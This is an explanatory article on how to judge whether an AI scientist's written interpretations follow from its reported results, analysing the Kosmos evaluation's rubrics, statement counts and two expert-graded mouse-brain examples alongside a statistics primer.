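# Judging whether AI-written scientific conclusions follow from the reported results

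## What does it mean to judge an interpretation without redoing the analysis?

An AI scientist is an AI system that analyses data, searches the literature and writes up conclusions with little human help. These systems differ in how much of the work they do. Sakana's AI Scientist runs computational experiments and writes manuscripts about them, but only within machine learning. Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. Edison Scientific's Kosmos takes a dataset and a broad research goal from a scientist and works for up to twelve hours, alternating between data analysis and reading. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Each line of discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims.

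Somebody has to check those claims, and running the code again settles only some of them.

### Three kinds of statement

Mitchener and colleagues sorted the statements in Kosmos reports by where they came from. Some report numbers, comparisons or patterns that the system computed from the dataset. Others repeat what earlier papers found. The rest are interpretations, which state what the results mean. A reader can use a notebook of code to trace a number to its source, but not to confirm that the system interpreted the number correctly.

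An invented trial makes the difference plain. Researchers recruit 100 people with high blood pressure, assign 50 of them at random to a new drug, and give the other 50 (the control group) a dummy pill. After twelve weeks the upper blood-pressure reading averages 138 in the drug group and 144 in the control group, in the usual unit, mmHg. An AI scientist receives the data and writes three sentences:

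- "Mean pressure was 6 mmHg lower in the drug group than in the control group (p = 0.014)."
- "Earlier trials found similar differences with related drugs."
- "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these."

A reviewer can check the sentence about the 6 mmHg by computing the difference from the data file, and the one about earlier trials by finding and reading those trials. Neither method helps much with the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure. To judge that claim, she has to compare it with the trial's result and design. It is a reasonable inference because patients were assigned to the drug at random, the pill was the only planned difference between the groups, and a gap of 6 mmHg would be unusual if the drug did nothing. If the AI scientist had written "The drug prevents strokes", she could see without opening the data file that the conclusion didn't follow, because nobody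 in the trial counted strokes.

Reading results this way requires a few statistical terms. The mean is the average. The standard deviation measures how widely individual values scatter around the mean; suppose it is 12 mmHg in each group. The standard error of the mean measures how precisely a sample estimates the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here $12/\sqrt{50}$, or about 1.7 mmHg. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. The effect size is the magnitude of the difference, either in its own units (6 mmHg) or in standard deviations (6/12 = 0.5).

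The "±" sign regularly confuses readers who have only the written results, because the figure after it may be either a standard deviation or a standard error. The same 50 people can be described as "138 ± 12" using the standard deviation or "138 ± 1.7" using the standard error. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, complains that many authors choose the standard error to make their data look less variable. A judge who knows which figure is reported and how many people were in the group can convert one into the other.

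The p-value is the other trap, because it mixes the size of an effect with the size of the sample. The p-value in the invented trial comes from dividing the difference by its own standard error:

$$\frac{6}{12\sqrt{2/50}} = 2.5$$

Now suppose the trial had 5,000 people in each group and found a difference of only 0.6 mmHg:

$$\frac{0.6}{12\sqrt{2/5000}} = 2.5$$

The second result has practically the same p-value as the first, but the effect is a tenth as large. A doctor would care about the first result but probably not the second. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* (D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez et al., 2024) also explains that a p-value above 0.05 does not demonstrate the absence of an effect. So if a system reports p = 0.2 and concludes "the drug does nothing", a reader can again see from the text alone that the conclusion doesn't follow.

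### An "if" in the verdict

The reviewer's verdict on "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these" depends on the 6 mmHg figure being right, which she never checked. She is making a conditional judgement about whether the claim is a reasonable inference from the results, assuming they are right. The summary of results that she receives and takes as correct is called the given context. Mitchener and colleagues had experts judge Kosmos's interpretations this way, and the interpretations did much worse than the system's data analysis.

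Judging an interpretation without redoing the analysis separates two problems that need different repairs. A conclusion can go wrong because the number behind it is wrong, in which case somebody has to fix the code. It can also go wrong because the number doesn't support it, in which case the conclusion has to be removed even if the code is correct.

Logicians have long made a similar distinction between validity and soundness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Its example argues that every toaster can travel through time because every toaster is made of gold and anything golden can travel through time. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the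 premises were, but it is not sound because both premises are false. Its validity can be checked without finding out whether the premises are true, much as an interpretation can be judged against the reported results without looking at the data.

The parallel is only partial, because almost no scientific interpretation is valid in the logician's sense. Every number in the invented trial could be correct and the drug could still be useless, since chance alone sometimes produces a gap of that size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls such inferences ampliative, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain, and true premises make it more likely but not certain. CAUL OER Collective's *Introduction*, a chapter on soundness and cogency, uses "strong" for these arguments as logicians use "valid" for deductive ones, and adds that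 a strong argument can still rest on premises the reader knows to be false. The conditional judgement tests strength in this sense, but how much strength is enough is not defined as precisely as validity is.

Results can be right or wrong, and inferences good or bad, which gives four combinations. The table fills them in from the invented trial.

| | Good inference | Bad inference |
|---|---|---|
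| **Right result** | The data do contain the 6 mmHg difference. The system concludes: "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these." | The data do contain the 6 mmHg difference. The system concludes: "The drug prevents strokes." |
| **Wrong result** | The code put some patients in the wrong group, and the real difference is zero. The system reports 6 mmHg and concludes: "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these." | The code put some patients in the wrong group and shrank a real difference of 6 mmHg to 2 (p = 0.41). The system concludes: "The drug has no effect." |

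A conditional judgement distinguishes the columns of this table but not the rows. Both entries under "good inference" pass, including the one where the drug does nothing. Mistakes of that kind do occur. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a class of membrane fats and the compound carnosine in one group of mice. An expert who redid the analysis found only a weak correlation, with a p-value of about 0.3, and concluded that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values of some of the mice. A sensible interpretation of the reported correlation would still have passed.

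A claim that doesn't follow from the results may still be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that finding a flaw in an argument is not enough to reject its conclusion. Some blood-pressure drugs do prevent strokes, and the invented one may be among them, but this trial gives too little reason to think so.

### Sentences that mix a result with an interpretation

Written conclusions usually mix results with interpretation. Take the sentence "The significantly lower pressure in the drug group makes the drug a good first treatment for hypertension." A judge can separate the two by asking, for each part of the sentence, whether a new analysis of the data could settle it. Anyone with the data file could check whether pressure was significantly lower, so that part is a result, and the judge takes it as correct. Whether the drug is a good first treatment depends on its side effects,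 its price and what the alternatives do, none of which is in the file, so that part is the interpretation she judges.

A judge may assume that a result stated within an interpretation is correct only if the given context contains that result. Suppose the AI scientist had written, "The steady fall in pressure over the twelve weeks shows that patients do not become tolerant to the drug." If the context gives only the final readings, "steady" is an unreported result. The instruction to assume that the results are correct doesn't cover it, so someone would have to check it against the data.

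"Significant" needs similar care because it can mean either that a p-value fell below a threshold (the statistical sense) or that a result is important (the everyday sense). Recalculation can settle only whether the p-value fell below the threshold.

A conclusion from Kosmos is harder to classify. In the brains of cooled mice, Kosmos found that certain precursors of nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) had decreased while finished nucleotides had increased. It took this as a sign that cells had switched on "salvage", the pathway that recycles old nucleotide parts. The changes in level are results, but the claim about salvage is an interpretation, even though Kosmos tried to settle it by correlating the finished nucleotides with the raw materials for making them from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues note that the dataset contained only steady-state levels of each substance, while measuring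 a pathway's activity requires data on flow over time. No analysis of this dataset could have settled the question, although a different experiment might. The test is therefore whether the data in hand could settle a claim, so an empirical claim can still be an interpretation of a particular dataset.

A system can also do some of the sorting in advance. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes AgentSLR, a workflow in which language models screen papers on diseases such as Ebola, extract the data and draft a review. The drafting instructions allow interpretation only in blocks that open with the label "AI-Interpretation". Outside these blocks, every claim about a number or a category must refer to a figure, a table or the dataset's statistics. Inside them, the model may suggest what the findings imply for outbreak surveillance,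 but it must mark the suggestions as hypotheses and introduce no new numbers. A language model then scores the draft on several points, including whether interpretation appears only in the labelled blocks.

The researchers had found that summaries written without such constraints tended towards over-interpretation. They did not evaluate the finished reviews, so nobody knows yet how reliable the labels are, and a loaded adjective in a descriptive passage could go unlabelled. The ban on new numbers still helps a judge, because any figures a block relies on should already appear outside it with their source.

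### A precedent from drug research

Medical researchers separated results from conclusions by hand well before there were AI scientists. Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, collected 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure. A meta-analysis pools the data of several studies into one estimate. They coded each result as favourable if the statistics favoured the drug under study, and as not favourable otherwise. They coded the conclusion separately, from the text of the meta-analysis, and did not pool the trials again. One item in their checklist for the quality of a meta-analysis asked for a conditional judgement of whether the data presented supported the stated conclusions.

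Of the 124 meta-analyses, 49 had financial ties to a single drug company. Among these, 27 (55%) had favourable results and 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions, so at least 18 had favourable conclusions without favourable results. Ties to one company had no significant association with favourable results, but they were associated with favourable conclusions. After adjustment for quality, the odds of a favourable conclusion were about five times as high for these meta-analyses as for the others, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.5 to 17). Conclusions matched results closely in meta-analyses funded by non-profit bodies. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would have found no problem with the company-funded work.

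Yank and colleagues compared only whether results and conclusions were favourable, which is coarser than judging each inference. A favourable conclusion can be reasonable without a favourable result. If a new drug only equals an established one, Yank and colleagues would code the result as not favourable, yet the authors might fairly recommend the drug because it has fewer side effects. Such cases could explain some of the gap between results and conclusions, but it is harder to see why they would be concentrated in meta-analyses backed by a single company.

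The coding of conclusions was also less reliable than the coding of results. One researcher, who knew who had funded each meta-analysis, coded all of them, and a second, who did not know, coded a random 24. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.74 for results and 0.60 for conclusions. A published reply, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), called this setup a clear opening for bias because the researchers expected to find a link with funding. The journal's editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, conceded that the coding was subjective but said the key findings were still likely to be robust.

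*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* later found a similar pattern in reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Results and conclusions agreed less often when the reviews' authors had financial conflicts of interest with the food industry (risk ratio 0.55). Five reviews reported unfavourable results but reached favourable conclusions, and authors with such conflicts wrote all five.

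## How did the Kosmos evaluation test interpretation, and what did it find?

Yank and colleagues scored the results and conclusions of drug research separately. In November 2025, Mitchener and colleagues did something similar for Kosmos, an AI scientist. They extracted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative, and classified each as coming from data analysis, the literature or interpretation. Scientists then marked each statement Supported or Refuted. They marked 79.4% of all the statements Supported, but only 57.9% of the interpretations.

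These percentages are easy to misread, because "Supported" meant something different for each type of statement.

### What the experts had to do

The paper includes the expert's instructions for one of the reports, on cooled mice. The expert received the report, the dataset and a random sample of statements, and had to read the report first for context. The instructions barred experts from following the report's links to code and papers or using them as evidence, so an expert couldn't confirm a number just by reading Kosmos's code and finding nothing wrong.

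To check a data-analysis statement, the expert ran a new analysis of the dataset in Python. The numbers didn't have to match exactly, as long as the new analysis addressed the claim's central idea. A statement was Supported if the expert reproduced the claim and Refuted if the new analysis contradicted it.

To judge a literature statement, the expert searched for papers. One obviously wrong part was enough to mark the statement Refuted, but the expert could choose Supported if some parts had support and the rest was unclear. One expert refuted the claim that carnosine has "specialized roles" at the cell membrane because carnosine dissolves in water and so probably does much of its work away from the membrane. The expert also found little evidence for another part of the claim.

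Interpretations had their own rubric, which matches the conditional judgement almost word for word. The expert had to decide whether the claim was "a scientifically accurate interpretation based only on the report context", without doing any data analysis and assuming that the given context was correct. The claim was rated Supported if it was "a logically reasonable inference given the report and context", and Refuted if it was not.

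The rubric tested whether an interpretation was a reasonable inference, so one rated Refuted could still be true, as with the claim about strokes in the invented trial. Mitchener and colleagues nevertheless call the share rated Supported the accuracy of the interpretations. The overall figure of 79.4% therefore averages the results of three different tests: reproducing an analysis, finding support in the literature and judging an inference.

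The interpretation rubric also leaves a few things for the expert to settle:

- It mentions both "the report" and "context", but asks the expert to assume only that the given context is correct. A Kosmos report contains many other interpretations, and the rubric doesn't say whether one of them may serve as a premise for the next.
- It has no rule for claims with several parts. The literature rubric does, and a fairly lenient one.
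- It restricts the expert to the context, yet nobody can tell whether an interpretation is scientifically accurate without knowing some science. The experts must have brought in background knowledge, and the rubric doesn't say how much they could use.

These gaps could have raised or lowered Kosmos's score. An expert who refuted any claim with one weak part would have lowered it, while one who accepted the report's other interpretations as premises would have raised it.

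### From Unsure to a verdict

At first the experts had a third option, Unsure, for interpretations that were ambiguous, lacked key information or were impossible to evaluate. For data analysis, Unsure also covered unclear results and analyses the expert didn't know how to do.

Mitchener and colleagues then reviewed every Unsure answer to determine whether the expert had been unable to do the analysis or the statement itself was malformed or insufficient. If the problem was the statement, they clarified it or supplied more information, then asked the same expert to choose between Supported and Refuted. Interpretations need no analysis, so the first problem should rarely arise with them, and an Unsure interpretation would normally have gone back to the expert.

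This procedure gave them scores that are simple to report, but it also changed what the experts were judging. After a clarification, the expert was grading a sentence that the evaluators had improved, or grading it against evidence that the original context had lacked. The paper doesn't give the number of Unsure answers or say how they ended up. The extra information may have rescued some interpretations and sunk others, so the direction of any bias is unknown. (Whether a judge should be able to stop at Unsure is a separate question, which depends on what the missing context is.)

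### The scores and the numbers behind them

The paper's text gives percentages for each type of statement but not counts, which can be worked out. A group needs at least 55 statements for a whole number of Supported verdicts to round to 85.5%, at least 28 for 82.1%, and at least 19 for 57.9%. These minimums add up to exactly 102, the total number of statements, so no other combination fits. The Supported verdicts then add up to 81, and 81 of 102 is 79.4%, which matches the overall figure.

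The table shows this reconstruction. Its last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which works fairly well for small samples. Each interval is roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the observed score.

| Type of statement | Statements | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
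| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The main finding about interpretation therefore rests on 19 sentences, eight of which failed. The interval for the share that passed runs from about 36% to 77%, so Kosmos could be getting most of its interpretations wrong or about three quarters of them right.

The gap between interpretation and data analysis is on somewhat firmer ground. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. The two groups together contain 74 statements, of which experts refuted 16. If those 16 verdicts had fallen at random, about four of them would have landed among the 19 interpretations. In fact eight did. The probability that exactly $k$ of them land there is

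$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{16}{k}\binom{58}{19-k}}{\binom{74}{19}}$$

The probabilities of eight or more refuted interpretations add up to 0.017. The usual two-sided test also counts outcomes in the other direction that are at least as improbable. Here the only such outcome is zero refuted interpretations, and including it raises the p-value to about 0.02.

That is decent evidence of a real difference, but one or two different verdicts would have weakened it. The p-value would have been 0.05 if one of the eight refuted interpretations had passed, and 0.17 if two had. The size of the difference is also very uncertain, with an observed gap of 28 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 5 to 50. The evidence for a difference between interpretation and literature is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.10 on the same test.

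Even these calculations are probably too optimistic, because they treat the statements as independent. All 102 came from three reports, and statements in the same report share a dataset and a storyline. If Kosmos misread one experiment, several of its interpretations could be wrong as a result. The method description also mentions only "the expert" for a given statement and doesn't report how often experts agreed. Agreement matters because changing a single verdict moves the interpretation score by five points. In *HERA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that measures quantum devices, two experts gave the same grade to only 65% of 145 items.

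The evaluation supports the claim that, in these three reports, Kosmos's interpretations held up less well than its data analysis. It doesn't support a precise failure rate, and it gives even less support for comparing Kosmos with another AI scientist whose score is 10 points higher or lower.

The evaluation shows why the overall score is a poor guide to Kosmos's conclusions. Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks, announcing the system alongside Mitchener and colleagues' paper, wrote that 79.4% of its "conclusions" are accurate. But only 19 of the 102 statements evaluated were interpretations, while the other 83 reported an analysis or repeated earlier literature. The overall score is high mainly because of those 83, and it would have been 75% if the three types had counted equally. If the sample is representative, about five of the 25 claims in a typical line of discovery are interpretations,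 and about two of those five don't follow from the results. Interpretations are often what a reader remembers, so two unsupported ones can be seriously misleading.

### An interpretation that passed

The paper prints one Supported and one Refuted interpretation with the expert's reasoning. Both concern the cooled mice. (The expert refuted the other claim, about a "modest yet coherent" change in membrane fats, mainly because the results were too thin to support it.)

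In the experiment, researchers activated neurons in a brain region that regulates body temperature. They did this chemogenetically, by giving the neurons an engineered receptor and then switching them on with a drug. Mice treated this way cool down and enter a state resembling torpor. Because these mice differ from ordinary mice in both temperature and neuron activation, comparing the two groups can't show which changes in the brain come from cooling. The researchers therefore activated the same neurons in another group of mice but housed them in warm surroundings, so that their temperature stayed near normal.

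According to the given context, two small molecules, betaine and carnosine, rose only in the cooled mice. Their levels also became strongly correlated in those mice, so mice with more of one had more of the other.

| Group | Mice | Neurons activated | Body temperature | Betaine and carnosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | No | Normal | No such change |
| Cooled | 6 | Yes | Allowed to fall | Raised and strongly coupled |
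| Kept warm | 5 | Yes | Held near normal | No such change |

Kosmos concluded that the coupling "indicates a temperature-dependent metabolic program, rather than an effect of neuronal activation alone".

This inference depends on comparing the cooled mice with those kept warm. Both groups had activated neurons, so if activation were enough to produce the coupling, the warm mice should have shown it too, and they didn't. The expert reasoned the same way and marked the claim Supported. Comparing the cooled mice with the controls couldn't have shown that activation alone isn't enough, because those groups differ in both temperature and activation.

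The given context also reports that several classic osmolytes, substances that cells accumulate to regulate their water content, did not change. This is evidence that the cells weren't simply responding to a disturbance in their water balance, which a reader might suspect because betaine is also an osmolyte. The expert didn't mention the unchanged osmolytes, and the claim about temperature doesn't depend on them.

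No group in the experiment was cold without activated neurons, so comparing the three groups can't establish whether cooling produces the coupling by itself or only when these neurons are active. Kosmos's claim allows for both possibilities because it includes the word "alone". The expert's explanation is a little less careful than the claim, because it concludes that differences between the two groups are "not due to chemogenetic activation", which ignores the possibility that activation is necessary but not sufficient.

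The experiment leaves other questions open. Cooling slowed the animals' metabolism, so the coupling may depend on the slowdown and only indirectly on temperature. The cooled and warm groups also lived at different air temperatures. The word "program" suggests that the cells regulate the two molecules together, but the results show only that their levels rose and varied together. An expert with a stricter idea of "reasonable" might have refuted the claim because of that word.

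The given context omits some uncertainty about the coupling. Another statement in the published examples, which an expert reproduced exactly, puts the correlation between betaine and carnosine at 0.910, falling to 0.744 (p = 0.149) after controlling for D-xylitol, a sugar alcohol. That p-value matches a sample of six mice, so the figures presumably describe the cooled group. With six mice, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.910 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. By the standard approximation, even a correlation of exactly zero in the five warm mice would not differ significantly from it (p of about 0.09). Kosmos's phrase "strict state-specificity" is therefore stronger than so few animals can justify, at least for the coupling. Supported was still a fair verdict, because the context presented the coupling as unique to cooling and the expert had to assume under the rubric that the context was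 correct.

### Does Kosmos confuse significance with value?

Mitchener and colleagues think the low interpretation score is likely due to Kosmos's tendency to conflate statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The tendency seems real, since Rodriques and Hinks also warned users that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

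It's less clear that this tendency would lower the score, because the rubric doesn't cover whether a finding is valuable. Suppose an AI scientist reports the trivial 0.6 mmHg difference in the larger invented trial by writing, "The drug lowers blood pressure very slightly." The sentence is useless to a doctor, but it is a reasonable inference, so an expert following the rubric should mark it Supported. A system with poor judgment about which findings matter could fill a whole report with such sentences and get an excellent score.

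There is some evidence that better-supported claims tend to be less valuable. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) ran five AI discovery systems on 40 tasks with real datasets. They had a language model score each claim from 1 to 5 for support, meaning how well the analysis backed it, and for value, meaning how much it added to a simple first look at the data. A system called OpenEvolve had the highest average for support (4.78) and the lowest for value (1.44). Excluding remarks about file formats and missing data, about two thirds of its claims were simple associations or statistical summaries. When Chen and colleagues made a plain agent keep track of patterns and organise competing hypotheses about them, its value score rose from 2.47 to 3.23, but its support score fell from 4.22 to 3.18.

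Kosmos was not among the five systems, and the support score covered restated results as well as interpretations. The language model's support scores also matched human ratings only roughly, coming within one point of the human average 86% of the time on a sample of about 120 claims. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if a tendency to favor trivial findings were enough to make claims fail.

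The paper's explanation does hold in a narrower form. Confusing statistical significance with value leads to bad inferences when the system claims that the result is valuable. For example, "The drug gives patients a worthwhile reduction in blood pressure" doesn't follow from a small p-value, and an expert should refute it. The Refuted example partly fits, since the expert doubted that the change in membrane fats was large enough to matter, but the expert also had other objections.

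Mitchener and colleagues also report that independent evaluators found Kosmos prone to "excessively strong claims". This matches the rubric much better, because the rubric penalises claims that are too strong for their results. For the same reason, it adds little to the finding that the experts refuted the claims. It doesn't specify whether Kosmos exaggerated the size of effects, their causes or how widely they apply.

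The rubrics may also explain part of the gap. Experts could pass a data analysis whose numbers were slightly off or a literature claim that was partly unclear, but the interpretation rubric had no similar allowance.

The experts' written explanations could help settle this. The instructions required one with every verdict, so there should be eight for the refuted interpretations, but the paper prints only one. The authors' explanation would look good if, in most of the other seven, the experts objected that a significant difference was too small to matter, and much weaker if they mostly objected to claims about causes or mechanisms.

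### Newer versions and newer tests

No revised version of these scores seems to have appeared. Researchers were still citing the 2025 preprint in October 2026, for instance in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026).

The 57.9% describes the version of Kosmos in the 2025 paper, which Edison Scientific has since replaced. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls that version "Legacy Kosmos". It took one prompt and worked on its own until it had finished. The new version writes code for nearly everything it does, discusses the approach with the scientist and responds to feedback along the way. This could plausibly improve its interpretations, since a scientist can now object to one before Kosmos builds on it, but White and colleagues give no new scores by type of statement.

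The company's newer measurements concern analysis. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) gave AI agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies and a plan for analysing it, and a program compared the files they produced with the published ones. The best model scored 0.48 in August 2026, meaning it reproduced about half of the files. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard of Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) with 0.523. The benchmark tests general language models and does not grade the conclusions they draw from their files, and Kosmos is not on the leaderboard. LABBench2, the only other entry in Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks*, doesn't repeat the Kosmos evaluation either. Edison Scientific's undated *FAQ* puts expert agreement with analytical outputs such as data analysis "above 75%" and gives no figure for interpretation.

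Outside the company, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited Kosmos in radiation biology within two weeks of its launch. In *When AI Does Science*, they tested its claims with new quantitative analysis rather than checking whether the claims followed from the results Kosmos had reported.

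## Why did the expert refute the "modest yet coherent" claim?

Like the claim about betaine and carnosine, the refuted interpretation that Mitchener and colleagues printed relies on the comparison between cooled mice and mice kept warm. Kosmos had found slightly more polyunsaturated fat in the brain membranes of the cooled mice. It called the difference a "modest yet coherent shift" and concluded that the brain was adapting its membranes to the cold.

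### What cold does to a membrane

The membrane around every animal cell consists largely of phospholipids, molecules with a head that mixes with water and two fatty tails that don't. They form a double layer with the tails on the inside. One of the most common phospholipids, phosphatidylcholine (PC), has a small molecule called choline in its head. The tails are fatty acids. A saturated fatty acid has no double bonds between its carbon atoms, so it is straight and packs tightly against its neighbours. A polyunsaturated fatty acid (PUFA) has two or more double bonds, which bend it and loosen the packing. Butter hardens in the fridge while sunflower oil stays liquid because butter is rich in saturated fat, which packs more tightly.

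Levental, Malmberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lipidomic and biophysical homeostasis of mammalian membranes counteracts dietary lipid perturbations* that lipid tails move less at low temperature, so the membrane contracts and becomes more viscous. This affects how proteins move within the membrane. Bacteria, fish and other organisms whose temperature follows their surroundings respond by replacing some saturated tails with unsaturated ones. Hibernating mammals respond similarly. *Mechanisms of energy metabolism reprogramming and homeostasis maintenance in overwintering hibernating animals* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names a higher proportion of PUFAs as the key mechanism that keeps hibernators' membranes fluid.

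The biology behind Kosmos's claim is sound, and adaptation is an obvious guess when cooled animals have more polyunsaturated membranes, but it is less clear that this biology applies to these mice. In the original experiment, described in *Preoptic activation induces a torpor-like hypothermic and hypometabolic state that is cerebroprotective* (Kamal, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the mice had cooled by only about 4 °C when the researchers removed their brains, 30 minutes after switching on the neurons. A hibernator's body temperature can fall as low as 2.9 °C.

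### The three proportions

The given context reports a "PUFA-PC proportion" for each group, apparently the share of phosphatidylcholine with polyunsaturated tails. The table adds the housing and body temperatures from the original experiment.

| Group | Neurons activated | Air temperature | Body temperature | PUFA-PC proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooled | Yes | About 22 °C | Fell by about 4 °C | 0.3100 ± 0.0041 |
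| Control | No | About 22 °C | Normal | 0.3063 ± 0.0063 |
| Kept warm | Yes | 36 °C | Normal | 0.2999 ± 0.0093 |

According to the context, the proportion was significantly higher in the cooled mice than in the mice kept warm, and the control group did not differ from either group.

The context also calls the shift "consistent with a strategic adaptation" to low temperature. This is an interpretation, but it appears among the results that the expert had to assume were correct. The expert evidently read the phrase literally, as allowing for adaptation but also for several other explanations. An expert who took it to mean that the brain *was* adapting would have had to accept much of Kosmos's claim, because the claim would mostly repeat that premise.

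### Five assertions in one sentence

Kosmos's sentence makes at least five assertions, and some of them have no reported figure behind them at all.

| Part of the claim | Reported figures that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The membranes shifted towards PUFAs | 0.3100 against 0.2999, which the context calls a significant difference |
| This was remodelling, as opposed to "wholesale lipid turnover" | None |
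| The shift is an adaptation to cold | The same two proportions, plus 0.3063 in the control group |
| It could help preserve membrane function | The size of the shift, but no measurement of how the membranes worked |
| It could supply raw material for protective lipid mediators (signalling molecules that cells make from certain PUFAs) | None, because the proportion pools all PUFAs |

Kosmos used "could" only in the last two parts of the sentence. It stated the main point, the adaptation to cold, without hedging.

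The expert wrote that it was unclear "without further statistics" whether the difference was meaningful. If "meaningful" meant "not due to chance", the objection was unfounded, because the difference was already described as significant in the context. The objection makes more sense as a doubt about the size of the difference, which most of the expert's other reasons also concern. The difference is about one percentage point, or 3% of the warm group's value.

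**Adaptation to cold.** The expert argued that the control group's intermediate value counts against a meaningful mechanism. Some subtraction, which appears neither in the paper nor in the expert's explanation, makes the argument clearer:

$$0.3100 - 0.2999 = 0.0101 = \underbrace{0.0037}_{\text{cooled above control}} + \underbrace{0.0064}_{\text{control above warm}}$$

Nearly two thirds of the gap is between the control mice and the mice kept warm, and neither group had cooled. The betaine example did not have this problem, because neither the control mice nor the warm mice showed the change.

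Kosmos's claim has a possible defence. Suppose that activating the neurons lowers the PUFA share by 0.0064 and that cooling then raises it by 0.0101. Comparing cooled with warm mice would then be the right way to measure the effect of cooling, and the control group would fall between them, as it does. But the warm mice also lived at 36 °C. Kamal and colleagues acknowledge that this housing introduced a second variable, and they suggest adding mice at 36 °C whose neurons are not activated. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether the hot air, the neurons or chance lowered the warm group's value.

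Even if the defence is right, it isn't enough to support Kosmos's claim of adaptation. A control mouse's membranes already suit a normal body temperature, so a cooled mouse's membranes would have to move beyond that composition to compensate for the cold. The cooled group's average was only 0.0037 above the control group's. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.003 to 0.011, so the cooled mice may have moved a percentage point beyond the controls or not at all. The comparison with the control group is a good reason to doubt the adaptation, but it doesn't rule it out.

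The expert doubted that such a small change could preserve membrane function at low temperature, and added that other changes in the membrane might counteract it. There is good evidence that such counteraction happens. Levental and colleagues fed cultured rat cells a PUFA called docosahexaenoic acid (DHA), and the share of phospholipids containing it rose from under 1% to about 15%. The cells responded by roughly doubling their fully saturated lipids and adding cholesterol. Their internal membranes loosened at first but returned to their original packing within 24 hours, even though the rise in DHA was far larger than the PUFA rise Kosmos found.

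Cancelling the extra fluidity was useful to those cells because they were warm, but it wouldn't be useful to cold cells. The experiment shows that the PUFA share alone is a poor measure of fluidity, though not that the mice's brains cancelled their extra fluidity. The heads of the phospholipids also affect fluidity. *Molecular Mechanisms of Lipid-Based Metabolic Adaptation Strategies in Response to Cold* describes a bacterium that, in the cold, increases its phosphatidylcholine and reduces another phospholipid that packs more tightly.

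The expert's remark about size is harder to assess. A 4 °C drop needs a smaller correction than the drop a hibernator undergoes, and the context doesn't show how much cooling a change of one percentage point in PUFA would offset. One point might be enough, but Kosmos needed to give a reason for thinking so and didn't.

Timing is another problem, though the expert didn't raise it. In the rat cells, the added DHA took about four hours to reach half its final level in the membranes. Thirty minutes is therefore early to expect much change, although a brain may rearrange its own fats faster than a cultured cell takes up new ones.

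The expert didn't comment on the part about remodelling or turnover, which is arguably the least supported of all. Turnover means breaking lipids down and replacing them. A membrane can replace all its lipids without changing their proportions, just as a bookshop can restock its entire inventory while novels stay at 30% of the shelves. The small size of the shift is therefore no evidence against turnover.

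The PUFA share can also rise without any increase in PUFAs. If a cell has 1,000 phosphatidylcholine molecules, 300 of which carry PUFAs, and it breaks down 32 of the others, the share rises from 0.300 to 300/968, or 0.310, which is the value in the cooled mice. This is realistic because Kamal and colleagues found signs of increased phosphatidylcholine breakdown in those mice. Their evidence was weak, since they used a threshold that results would pass by chance about a third of the time, but it points towards the process that Kosmos dismissed.

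The expert objected that PUFAs don't all contribute equally to **protective mediators**. The relevant ones are arachidonic acid, DHA and eicosapentaenoic acid, which the context doesn't report separately. Total PUFAs can rise while these three fall. *Dietary Lipids Affect the Onset of Hibernation in the Garden Dormouse* gives another reason not to pool PUFAs, as it describes "specific, even conflicting effects" of the two main families, omega-3 and omega-6. The expert accepted that the claim could be supported if the relevant PUFAs were increasing, but said there wasn't enough information. That could also have been a reason to answer Unsure.

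I think the verdict was fair, even on a lenient reading of the rubric, because the main assertion fails along with the minor ones.

### Is arithmetic on reported figures a data analysis?

The expert asked for "further statistics", and anyone can calculate some from the context. Welch's test compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally scattered, which suits these data because the warm mice varied more than twice as much as the cooled ones. If the ± figures are standard deviations and there were five warm mice, the test divides the gap by its standard error:

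$$\frac{0.0101}{\sqrt{0.0041^2/6 + 0.0093^2/5}} = 2.25$$

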